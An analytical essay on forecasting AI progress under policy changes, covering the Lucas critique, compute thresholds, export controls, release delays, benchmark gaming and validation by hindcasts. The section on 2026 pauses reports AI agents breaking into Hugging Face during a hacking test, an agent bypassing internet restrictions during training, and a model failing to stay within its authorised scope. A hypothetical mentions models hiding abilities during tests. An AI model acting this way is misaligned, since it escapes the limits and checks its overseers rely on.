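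The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios and assumes no new British government policy, so that officials can add their own proposal to each scenario and judge how well it would work. For example, a rule requiring the few largest developers to report their training runs would cover most of the frontier if a few companies led the field, but would probably miss many important developers in the Open Frontier scenario. Officials can find this weakness without knowing how likely that scenario is.

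If one policy does better than another in every scenario, officials don't need probabilities to choose between them. When they do need probabilities, a rough judgement may be enough. Suppose an emergency programme costs £1 billion and would prevent £8 billion of damage in Take-Off but achieve nothing in the other scenarios. On average, it is worth the money if Take-Off has more than a 12.5% chance, so officials only have to judge whether the chance is above that figure.

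This kind of test covers only the futures in the set. In the UK scenarios, a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than today's, so none of the five matches the OECD's stall. A policy that depends on AI continuing to improve could do well in all of them and fail if progress stopped.

### How wording affects a panel's answers

Critics raised the same concern about FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asked its members in 2025 to consider scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) objects that this was the least progress members could choose. Presenting it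 as the low end may have led them to expect more progress.

Connacher Murphy, an author of the panel's report, replied that members chose the scenario that best matched their view, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some members thought the slow scenario had already happened. Its software component looks less ambitious now that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour time horizon on METR's test tasks, though those tasks differ from real freelance jobs. But a panel that wants to know whether progress might stop still needs to include an option for that outcome.

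The second criticism is more serious for anyone who uses the numbers. The survey asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average answer for rapid progress was 23%. FRI originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But Bouchard points out that these answers don't measure probability, because someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it.

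Suppose a panel member thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and expects the whole panel to agree in 2030 about what happened. She would answer 23% if she reported the average share of votes she expects rapid progress to get, but zero if she reported the most likely share. We can't tell from the survey which of the two respondents meant. By December 2025, FRI had changed its report to describe the figures as predicted shares of the panel.

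Small changes in format can greatly change estimates of rare events. Bouchard cites an earlier FRI survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Murphy thinks this problem is specific to very low probabilities and doesn't count it as evidence against the three scenarios.

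Question format matters for conditional trees about extinction, where many of the answers are well below 1%. If the format shifts the estimates with and without an event by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same, and the forecast can still show which events people find most alarming. However, an estimate of how many lives a policy would save could be wrong by that factor. An organiser can test for this by randomly splitting the panel in half and giving each half a different version of the same conditional question.

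## Which assumptions fail when incentives or policy change?

When a user enters a compute cap into a model, the model's other inputs stay the same. Some of those inputs reflect decisions that developers made without a cap, such as how to split chips between training and experiments. If the cap changes those decisions, the scenario will be wrong even if the model fitted past data perfectly.

### Lucas's argument

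In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this argument against the models that governments used to plan economic policy. They had the form:

next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, random shocks)

F is a set of equations for quantities such as consumption and investment, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists changed the policy and kept θ fixed. Lucas pointed out that the equations describe people's decisions, which depend on what they expect to happen. A household's spending depends on the taxes it expects, so θ partly reflects how the government has set taxes until now and would change if the government set them differently.

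One of his examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Economists had estimated the effect of such credits as if companies expected each one to be permanent. Suppose a $100 machine loses 15% of its value a year and the company's cost of capital is 14%. Without a credit, using the machine for a year costs $114 (the price plus the cost of capital) minus the $85 it is worth afterwards, or $29. A permanent 10% credit lowers both the $114 and the $85 by a tenth, which saves the company $2.90. If the credit lasts only one year, the company pays $90 for the machine, but it is still worth $85 afterwards because buyers will soon have to pay full price for new ones. The company then saves $11.40, so it has much more reason to buy now.

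In Lucas's version, investment tax credits are repeatedly introduced and withdrawn. If they last a year on average and return after about five years, introducing one raises the desired stock of equipment by about 4.5 times the amount calculated for a permanent credit. The expected length of a cap on data centres could also affect investment. Companies would probably keep buying land and ordering power equipment if they expected the cap to last a year, but might cancel their plans if they expected it to last a decade.

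This objection applies even to models that forecast well. Lucas noticed that economic forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, ignored data from before 1947 and shifted their forecasts to correct recent errors. These adjustments worked well over short periods, but he took the need for them as a sign that the equations' parameters, θ, were drifting. AI forecasters do much the same when they prefer a trend that starts in 2024 to one that starts in 2019, or cut their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. These are sensible ways to forecast, but a number that needs frequent revision isn't a structural parameter.

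Lucas proposed treating policy as a rule that specifies how a government will act in each situation, and estimating how θ depends on that rule. This works only if people know and understand the rule. He thought no model could predict how people would respond to a series of unannounced, one-off decisions. By this reasoning, a published ten-year limit on training runs would be easier to model than case-by-case interventions by officials, even if both blocked the same runs.

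### When past data may be enough

In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, Sims (1982) accepted the logic of the critique but called it "a cautionary footnote" to policy analysis. He argued that governments rarely choose a permanent new rule and that most of their decisions follow a rule that changes slowly, so past data already include people's responses to similar decisions.

He compared this to predicting the effect of a tax on peanuts. An economist needs to know how the tax changes the price and quantity sold, but doesn't need separate estimates of supply and demand. Similarly, an equation can capture a policy's effect on expectations without describing how people form them.

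This defence is weaker for AI because it only works if something like the peanut tax has happened before. Developers have lived through chip shortages, price changes and export controls, but no government has capped frontier training runs. A model fitted to past data should therefore predict the effect of a late chip delivery better than the effect of a cap.

In 2003, Eric Leeper and Tao Zha proposed a way to tell which interventions we can assess with past data. They call an intervention modest if it is too small to change what people believe about the policy regime. Harrison (2014) applies the idea to central banks that announce their future interest rates, and argues that simulations of an announcement are reliable only if the announcement is unlikely to change those beliefs.

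A rough way to check whether an intervention is modest is to compare it with ordinary variation. Suppose a company's compute has doubled twice a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings (an invented figure). A year with 1.7 doublings would look like bad luck, and few people would change their plans. A year with one doubling would be more than three standard deviations below average. On these figures, halving compute growth is not a modest intervention, especially if it lasts for several years.

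McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show how analysts can sometimes use data to predict the effect of a larger change. Suppose a rule would cut chip supply by 10% this year and again next year. An analyst who adds up the effects of two surprise shortages assumes that the second cut catches companies unprepared, although they would have known about it from the start. McKay and Wolf would instead add the effect of a surprise cut today to the effect of news today about a cut next year. If the surprise slows progress by 4% and the news slows it by 3% (invented figures), the rule slows it by 7%, rather than the 8% implied by two surprises.

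A test of the method on interest rates used two kinds of past surprise, one short-lived and one gradual. These were enough to closely approximate several alternative rules, but not a rule that held the interest rate constant.

The method has two main conditions, and AI policy could break both. Effects must be proportional to the size of the change, which would not be true near the threshold in a research-feedback model. People must also respond only to the expected path of policy, not to what they learn from the decision. If a government ordered a pause after secret tests, investors and rival countries would infer something from the order about how powerful AI had become. McKay and Wolf add that their method is less suitable for policies that permanently change where the economy settles, and a lasting cap on compute growth would probably do so.

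Modellers can also fix an existing model by changing only how the people in it form expectations. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes a way to do this and applies it to two models of the American economy, making the people in each model expect the policy the user enters. A similar fix to a model of AI progress would let companies' chip purchases respond to an announced cap but keep the equation that links compute to capability.

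### Structural parameters that AI might change

Even if policy stayed the same, AI could change the research process that a model's parameters describe. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises this problem for a growth model that Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti calibrated on more than 40 years of data. Coey doubts that some of the model's supposedly structural parameters will stay constant as AI advances.

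Their equation for new ideas has the same form as the one used in most research-feedback models. Coey suggests that AI could make it easier to find and combine earlier work, which would raise the self-feedback elasticity. It could also help scientists direct their efforts, which would raise λ, the exponent on research effort. He acknowledges that the evidence so far is anecdotal.

A modest change in an elasticity could reverse a model's conclusion. In the earlier invented example, a self-feedback elasticity of 0.4 and a core loop of 0.4 added up to 0.8, so progress slowed without more labour or compute. If AI raised the self-feedback elasticity to 0.65, the total would be 1.05 and progress would accelerate. An economist with only data from before the change would still estimate 0.4. The elasticity could also fall, for example if AI systems quickly found most of the easy improvements.

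The randomised experiments that Cunningham and colleagues propose would help measure these parameters. But a company would have to repeat them as its AI improved, because results from one generation of models might not apply to the next.

### What each kind of model holds fixed

| Class of model | What it holds fixed | A change that would break it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted trends | The combined growth of all inputs, and the delay before release | Slower investment, or longer testing before release | Replace the date with inputs, and date models by when developers finished them |
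| Input-based models | The effect of compute on capability, and how developers divide it | A shift from one kind of training to another | Track each use of compute separately |
| Research-feedback models | How quickly ideas get harder to find, and how easily labour replaces compute | AI that changes how researchers work, or a long chip shortage | Let these parameters vary with AI capability and scarcity |
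| Models of developers' choices | Companies' goals and payoffs, and often their total compute | A policy that cuts investment, or a company that changes its goals | Let companies buy compute, and test several sets of payoffs |
| Expert judgement | Each expert's unstated view of how others would respond | A response the experts did not consider | Specify the response in the question, or ask about it separately |

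Models of developers' choices come closest to Lucas's proposal because they recalculate those choices when the rules change. But the predicted choices are only as reliable as the payoffs the modeller assumes for the developers.

In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) tested the value of economic theory in simulated economies, where the correct answers are known. Neural networks trained on data from one policy regime predicted ordinary conditions well, but their errors were up to about 40 times as large after extreme shocks. Xu then trained the same networks on data an economic model generated for rare conditions and different policies. This training reduced errors by a factor of 10 to 280 when a new policy rule pushed the economy into unfamiliar conditions. The reduction was smaller when the rule kept the economy within its usual range, as one would expect from Leeper and Zha's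 argument.

These economies followed the same theory that generated the extra training data, so the experiment measures the benefit of a correct theory. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of AI developers. Data from a mistaken model of their goals could make a forecast worse.

### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

The relationship between compute and capability has already changed once without any new legislation. Developers used to improve their models mainly by increasing pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. From 2024 they put much more effort into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. It argued that OpenAI got better returns from additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and expected GPT-6 to use more compute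 again. Lucas noted in a footnote that technology as well as policy can make parameters drift.

A forecast based on the largest training run can be badly wrong during such a shift. Suppose a new model uses half the training compute of one released six months earlier but has three times its time horizon. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a 1% increase in effective compute raises the horizon by 0.454%, so tripling the horizon requires 11 times the effective compute. With half the training compute, algorithms must have become about 22 times as efficient. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, which would be less than a twofold gain in six months.

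The extra gain might come largely from a change in training that developers can't repeat. If so, a forecaster who extrapolated the 22-fold gain would predict far too much progress. But one who expected less compute to mean a weaker model would already have been wrong about its horizon. Whitfill and colleagues' main forecasts are less exposed because they use OpenAI's total research compute, which includes the chips it moved from pre-training to other research. They still assume that OpenAI will keep dividing those chips in the same way.

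Laws that use training compute to identify powerful models have a similar problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. Suppose one model takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to pre-train, while its more capable successor takes 6 × 10^25 for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, or 8 × 10^25 in total. Both models would exceed the EU's threshold, but the California law would cover only the weaker one.

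Both laws already count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but this doesn't solve the problem, because capability per operation has changed and neither threshold includes the compute a model uses to answer users' questions after release. If the duties above a threshold are expensive, developers also have a reason to improve models in ways the threshold doesn't count.

The European Commission can reduce this problem by designating a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. This makes the law harder to avoid, but also harder to model because developers have to guess how officials will use their discretion.

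### Chip export controls

American restrictions on selling AI chips to China are the closest real example of an imposed cut in compute. The rules of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading chip with connections slow enough to sell legally in China. A year later, the US government changed the criteria and blocked the H800.

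The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report describes software that hides much of the delay from moving data between chips. A forecasting model that held algorithms fixed would have missed this response and overestimated the effect of the first export rule. The controls may still have had some effect, since DeepSeek might have made more progress with better chips.

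A long export control could also have different effects from a short one. A Chinese developer that expects to regain access next year may wait or rent chips abroad. If it expects to lose access permanently, it has more reason to adapt its software to Chinese chips, and the makers of those chips have more reason to expand.

American policy has made these expectations hard to form. In 2025, the US government restricted sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, and reversed the decision within months. In December it said it would allow sales of the more powerful H200. A modeller could enter the number of chips each decision affected, but would have little basis for estimating how companies respond to a stable rule, because they haven't had one for long.

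### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

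A scenario from 2025 that treated the old pledge as fixed would therefore predict pauses that Anthropic no longer promises. Under the new policy, whether Anthropic pauses also depends on its rivals' position, so a policy that slowed them and widened Anthropic's lead could make a pause at Anthropic more likely. A model that represents each company's pledge as a fixed capability limit would miss this effect.

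Sims describes a general reason to be careful with promises, drawing on the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A promise can bring benefits as soon as someone makes it, because other people act on it. When the time comes to keep it, those benefits are in the past and only the drawbacks remain. An AI company might gain public trust by making a pledge, then find that keeping it might mean losing customers to a rival. A modeller should therefore ask what a company would lose by breaking its pledge.

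The pauses of August and September 2026 were responses to incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

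On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

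We can learn little from these events about the effect of a legal pause. The companies stopped because their models had become capable enough to cause trouble, so comparing progress in paused and unpaused months would mix the effect of pausing with the effect of being at a dangerous stage. The pauses were also short. If horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave the horizon only about 8% lower than it would have been, which is far too small a difference for METR's tests to detect. METR's examination of Anthropic doesn't help either, because a pause in a few training environments would not be visible in an average over many months.

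The pauses do give some evidence about how companies respond to incidents. Grossman argues in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that economists can forecast better by treating policy as a choice. For AI, this would mean modelling both what leads a company or government to pause and what happens afterwards.

But a new law could change that response too. OpenAI disclosed its incidents when no law automatically required a pause after disclosure. If every reported incident triggered a three-month pause, companies would have a reason to search less hard for incidents or to describe them as minor. The number of reports might then fall while the danger stayed the same.

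### When developers withhold their best models

Most public data record a model when its developer releases it. If developers wait longer to release models, progress appears to slow even if research continues at the same pace.

Suppose a company's internal capability doubles every four months, and the delay before release grows from two months to eight over a year. At the start of the year, the public has a model that was finished two months earlier. At the end, it has one finished eight months earlier, in month 4. The public has therefore seen only six months of progress in a year, or one and a half doublings, so capability appears to double every eight months. In general:

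apparent doubling time = true doubling time / (1 − monthly growth of the delay)

Here the delay grows by half a month every month, which gives 4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8 months. In the table, internal capability is set to 1 at the start, and the delay is assumed to stay at eight months in the second year.

| | Start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal model | 1 | 8 | 64 |
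| Delay before release | 2 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Best released model | 0.7 | 2 | 16 |

Released models improve less than threefold in the first year and eightfold in the second. A law limiting compute that took effect at the start would have had no effect on research, but an outsider might conclude that it had halved the pace of progress for a year and then stopped working. The release delay also matters by itself, because the best internal model goes from 1.4 times as capable as the best public one at the start to four times as capable by the end of the first year.

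Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra widened this gap at OpenAI. Which measure to use depends on the scenario. Public misuse and revenue depend mostly on released models, whereas the speed of AI research inside a company depends on the models its staff can use. Zvi Mowshowitz's comparison of Anthropic's progress with and without its newest internal models suggests that the choice of measure already affects results.

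To distinguish a longer delay before release from slower research, a modeller needs to know when each model reached its tested capability inside the company. Developers could give these dates to an outside evaluator in confidence, including dates for models they never release.

### How incentives distort the measures

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1974 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) connects this to the Lucas critique, because banks change their behaviour when regulators change the rules. AI developers can also change their behaviour in response to benchmarks, since high scores attract customers and investors.

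Sarma and colleagues give several examples. GPT-4 could guess the missing answer options on a popular knowledge test 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversation and submitted it to a public leaderboard, but released a different version. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's result.

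Developers also choose what to publish. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that developers often use non-standard prompts for the scores they report, and that outside evaluators often get much lower scores. If this exaggeration were constant, it would raise the level of a trend but not its slope. A conditional scenario is more likely to be wrong when a policy changes how much developers gain from a high score, because the exaggeration could then change too.

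Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year, with 12 points from real improvement and 3 from training aimed at the benchmarks. A new law then imposes costly duties on developers whose models score high. They stop training for the benchmarks, and the index rises by only 12 points a year. The law appears to have slowed AI by a fifth, although real progress hasn't changed. If developers also hid some of their models' abilities during tests, the apparent effect would be larger. Scores can be hard to interpret even without a law that rewards low ones, as GPT-5.6 Sol's disputed horizon shows.

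The same problem affects taxes on AI use. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, reports Dave Friedman's objection to taxing AI providers for each token, a small unit of text that a language model processes. Providers design the software that divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the token count without changing what their models do. A forecaster who used token counts to measure AI activity would then mistake this response to the tax for a fall in activity.

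Evaluators can limit these distortions by keeping test questions secret, replacing them often and running the tests themselves. Comparing several measures also helps, especially if developers have no reason to manipulate some of them. If a benchmark score stalls after a new law but customers keep giving models harder tasks, the benchmark may have become less informative.

### When forecasts change investment

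Forecasts can also change the progress they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry planned around it, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their rivals to do so. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Forecasts of rapid AI progress may similarly attract money and talent, but they may also prompt regulation that slows progress.

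This can make a policy's long-run effect larger than its first-year effect. Suppose companies invest according to published forecasts, so that:

actual compute growth = 20% + 0.6 × forecast growth

A forecast of 50% is then right, because 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 50%. A forecast of 80% would be too high, but publishing it would raise actual growth to 68%.

Suppose a law reduces the first term from 20% to 10%. If everyone still expects 50%, growth falls to 40%. Forecasters notice and lower their numbers, companies invest less, and growth falls again until forecasts and actual growth agree at 25%. The law eventually reduces growth by 25 percentage points, but an analyst with data from the first year alone would estimate 10.

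Published scenarios about rivals could have a similar effect if companies' choices depend on what they expect from each other, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. A widely believed forecast that every pause will collapse could help make pauses collapse. In that case, a modeller predicting what companies would do has to include the forecasts they are likely to read.

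## How can a conditional model be validated?

We can score a conditional forecast directly only if its condition occurs, and most conditions never do. If a forecaster publishes forecasts for ten unrelated policies, each with a 10% chance of adoption, there is a 35% chance that governments adopt none of them. Even when a condition occurs, one outcome is weak evidence. In the earlier example, a forecaster gave AI a 20% chance of reaching a milestone under a cap on compute. If governments imposed the cap and AI reached the milestone anyway, the result would favour a rival who had said 40% by only two to one. We also couldn't check whether the first forecaster's 60% for a world without the cap was right.

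Modellers therefore need tests that don't depend on the condition occurring. The most informative ones check how a model's inputs affect its output.

### Conditional hindcasts

A conditional hindcast feeds a model the actual inputs from a past period and compares its output with what happened. This separates mistakes about the inputs from mistakes about their effects. Mistakes about effects matter more for a scenario, because the user chooses the inputs.

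In a hypothetical example, a forecaster uses a model in which the time horizon grows by the same factor as compute. She expects compute to grow eightfold over some period, so she forecasts that the horizon will too. Compute actually grows fourfold and the horizon sixfold.

| Comparison | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecast and actual horizon growth | 8 / 6 | 1.33 times too high |
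| Assumed and actual compute growth | 8 / 4 | 2 times too high |
| Model's output for the actual compute, and actual horizon growth | 4 / 6 | 1.5 times too low |

The published forecast looks fairly good only because the two mistakes partly cancel (2 / 1.5 = 1.33). It makes the model seem to exaggerate progress slightly, but the hindcast shows that the model predicts too little progress for a given amount of compute. A government that used it to predict progress under a cap would probably underestimate how fast AI would keep improving.

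We can already run a rough hindcast of the proportional model from Whitfill and colleagues. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's original paper. If compute kept growing at its usual rate, the model implies that time horizons would have doubled every seven months, as usual, and so grown only 2.4-fold over that period. For the model to produce sixfold growth, compute would have had to double twice as often as usual.

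The gap casts some doubt on the model but doesn't refute it. METR later corrected an error that had raised some recent horizons, which could reduce the sixfold figure to about fivefold, and estimates for individual models can be wrong by a factor of two. Together, these could just about explain the gap. The comparison is also rough because the compute record covers only OpenAI. Whitfill and colleagues have released a web app that converts any compute path into a path for the time horizon, so anyone could repeat the test properly if OpenAI published its compute.

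In a fair hindcast, the modeller sets the parameters without data from the test period. Whitfill and colleagues estimated their ratio of horizon growth to compute growth from OpenAI's whole record, so the model's match with that record isn't a test. They could instead estimate the ratio from data up to 2022 and then enter the actual compute for 2023 to 2025. Even then, they would have chosen the equations knowing roughly what happened in those years. Similarly, the METR results that Kokotajlo and Lifland used to update the AI Futures Model in early 2026 can't be used to test the updated version.

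### What economists test for

Central banks routinely publish forecasts that assume a particular path for interest rates. *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions* (Clark and McCracken, 2015) found that economists had done little work on evaluating such forecasts. The paper studied tests for vector autoregressions, a common type of model in which each variable depends on recent values of all the variables, and applied the tests to forecasts of economic growth, investment and inflation, given the short-term interest rate.

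The tests cover bias, efficiency and equal accuracy. Forecasts are unbiased if their errors average zero, and efficient if nobody could have predicted the errors from information available at the time, including the forecasts themselves. A test of equal accuracy checks whether one model's errors are larger than another's by more than chance would explain.

Efficiency is especially important for estimating the effect of a policy. Suppose a model forecasts that the time horizon will double once in years when compute grows slowly and three times in years when it grows fast, but the horizon actually doubles 1.5 times in the slow years and 2.5 times in the fast ones. If there are equally many slow and fast years, the errors average zero and the model passes the test for bias. But its low forecasts are too low and its high forecasts are too high, so it fails the efficiency test. The difference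 it forecasts between slow and fast years is twice the true one, so it could greatly exaggerate the effect of a cap on compute.

A test of equal accuracy could compare a compute-based model, given the compute actually used, with a simple trend line. If the compute-based model is no more accurate, past data give no reason to prefer it, though it may still be the only one of the two that can represent a cap on compute.

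The main obstacle for AI is a shortage of data. OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 contains at most seven yearly changes. If a model's yearly errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings (an invented figure), their average must exceed about 0.28 doublings to be statistically significant. A model could therefore be wrong by about 20% a year in the same direction without failing the test.

### Why a good fit can't settle a policy's effect

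After the hindcast above, the modeller could correct the model by making the horizon more sensitive to compute, so that a fourfold increase in compute produces a sixfold increase in the horizon. Alternatively, the modeller could keep the original relationship and add a 1.5-fold gain per period from something unrelated to compute, such as better training data. Both versions fit the past perfectly, but they give different forecasts for the next period if compute growth changes.

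| Compute growth in the next period | Horizon growth if it is more sensitive to compute | Horizon growth with a separate 1.5-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 6-fold | 6-fold |
| Twofold | 2.4-fold | 3-fold |
| None | None | 1.5-fold |

More years of fourfold compute growth would not help choose between them. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in a footnote about their test on Llama and Qwen models. The test checks whether a given percentage increase in compute always raises the horizon by the same percentage, but it can't distinguish their model from others with that property.

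A model can pass every hindcast and still mispredict the effect of an intervention. In the coffee example, a line fitted to past prices and sales predicts free-market demand well but fails under a price control. Compute has a similar problem because investors may pay for more of it after seeing an impressive new model. Some of the past relationship between compute and capability would then reflect capability's effect on compute.

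Matching a calibration target is weaker evidence still. If a model has as many adjustable parameters as targets, the modeller can usually make it match all of them, even if its equations are wrong. The 18-month takeoff period in Gan's model is therefore no evidence for it. The model can be tested only against facts that weren't used to calibrate it, such as the developer's accounts that Gan later compared with the assumed split of compute.

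A calibrated model can still be useful for comparisons. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project first chose parameters that put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. It then added an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and human labour, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The first range is not evidence that the model is right, because the parameters were chosen to produce it. The model did calculate the delay of roughly six months to a year, but that result is only as reliable as the model's equations.

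### Natural experiments

Events that change one input for reasons unrelated to AI progress can provide evidence about causes. For example, an earthquake at a chip factory might delay one developer's order but not another's. Suppose both developers' compute had been doubling twice a year and their time horizons 1.7 times a year. The delay cuts the first developer's compute growth to one doubling a year, and its horizon growth falls to 1.1 doublings, while the second developer's rises to 1.9.

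The better estimate of the delay's effect is 0.8 doublings, the gap between the two developers. A before-and-after comparison would give 0.6, but it leaves out the speedup the first developer would probably have had if its chips had arrived. The proportional model would have predicted a fall from 1.9 to 0.95, which is slightly too large.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the delayed developer may have kept up partly by learning from the other one. It would get less of this help under a law that slowed both, so the effect of a general cap could be larger than 0.8 doublings. Second, an effect of this size is smaller than the uncertainty in many individual horizon estimates, although some of the measurement error would cancel because METR gives both developers' models the same tasks.

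Nobody has yet found a natural experiment this clean for frontier AI. The pauses of 2026 don't qualify, because the companies' own models prompted them. Export controls on chips come closer, but China's government and companies responded in many ways at once, and the rules kept changing. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials inside companies, which would avoid most of these problems.

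### Forecasts of intermediate quantities

Modellers can also test predictions about quantities they can measure within a year or two, such as revenue, compute and benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project did this for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about progress towards superintelligence that it published in April 2025.

| Quantity | Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
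| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of the first $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, the Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The overall figure depends heavily on the averaging method. The 65% comes from averaging across categories. The average of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and their median is 84%. Both are higher because seven of the predictions were about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. The Project averaged across categories because it considers compute a less important sign of progress than capability. But for a conditional model, it would be better to grade compute and capability separately. If compute grows as predicted and capability doesn't, the assumed effect of compute on capability was probably too strong.

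Even a single category can be hard to interpret. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the Project's 2025 model that matched the pace of *AI 2027*. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the Project originally published, but that curve was drawn incorrectly. A reader who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the model greatly overestimated the pace of progress.

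AI's contribution to software research was behind schedule for another reason. The AI Futures Project explains that *AI 2027* started from too high an estimate because it came out before METR's study of experienced programmers, which found that they worked more slowly with AI tools. The Project's figure for late 2025 was about the same as its original figure for early 2025. The shortfall is partly an error in the starting point, which doesn't show that the predicted growth rate was wrong.

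The Project also used the 65% figure to make new forecasts. Kokotajlo notes that if events continue at about 65% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder will arrive in 2028. This forecast treats very different errors as one general slowdown and assumes that the slowdown will continue.

Expert surveys have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents to an AI Digest survey expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. Their forecast of the leading companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

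Success on such questions may not carry over to longer forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone can be well calibrated on whether AI will reach a certain benchmark score next year but poorly calibrated on when it will match humans in general ability. They also cite a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Neither type of question directly tests what a forecaster thinks a policy would do.

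Intermediate forecasts are more useful if each one tests a step in the argument. An audit of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, checked the essay's calculation one driver at a time. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions, with three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so later results are harder to explain away. Researchers could test a model of a compute cap the same way, with separate forecasts for how many experiments a developer would run, how much its algorithms would improve and how much more capable its AI would become.

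### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis means varying one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. It can identify the assumptions that most need evidence, but it can't show that a model is right.

In March 2026, for example, METR fixed a mistake in how it estimated time horizons. A penalty for steep curves had made each model's success rate appear to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. This exaggerated growth by raising the estimated 50% horizons of strong models and tending to lower those of weak ones. The fix reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. If a two-year fit gave a doubling time of 131 days, lowering only the final horizon by 20% would lengthen the doubling time to about 139 days.

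METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then examined other choices that could affect the estimates.

| Change to the method | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Use a different reasonable curve for success rates | Up to 35% lower |
| Exclude tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task | 10 to 15% lower |
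| Correct for errors in estimates of task length | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is possible |

Most of these alternatives stay within METR's published intervals, which are very wide. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these alternatives, often making a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

In one test, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

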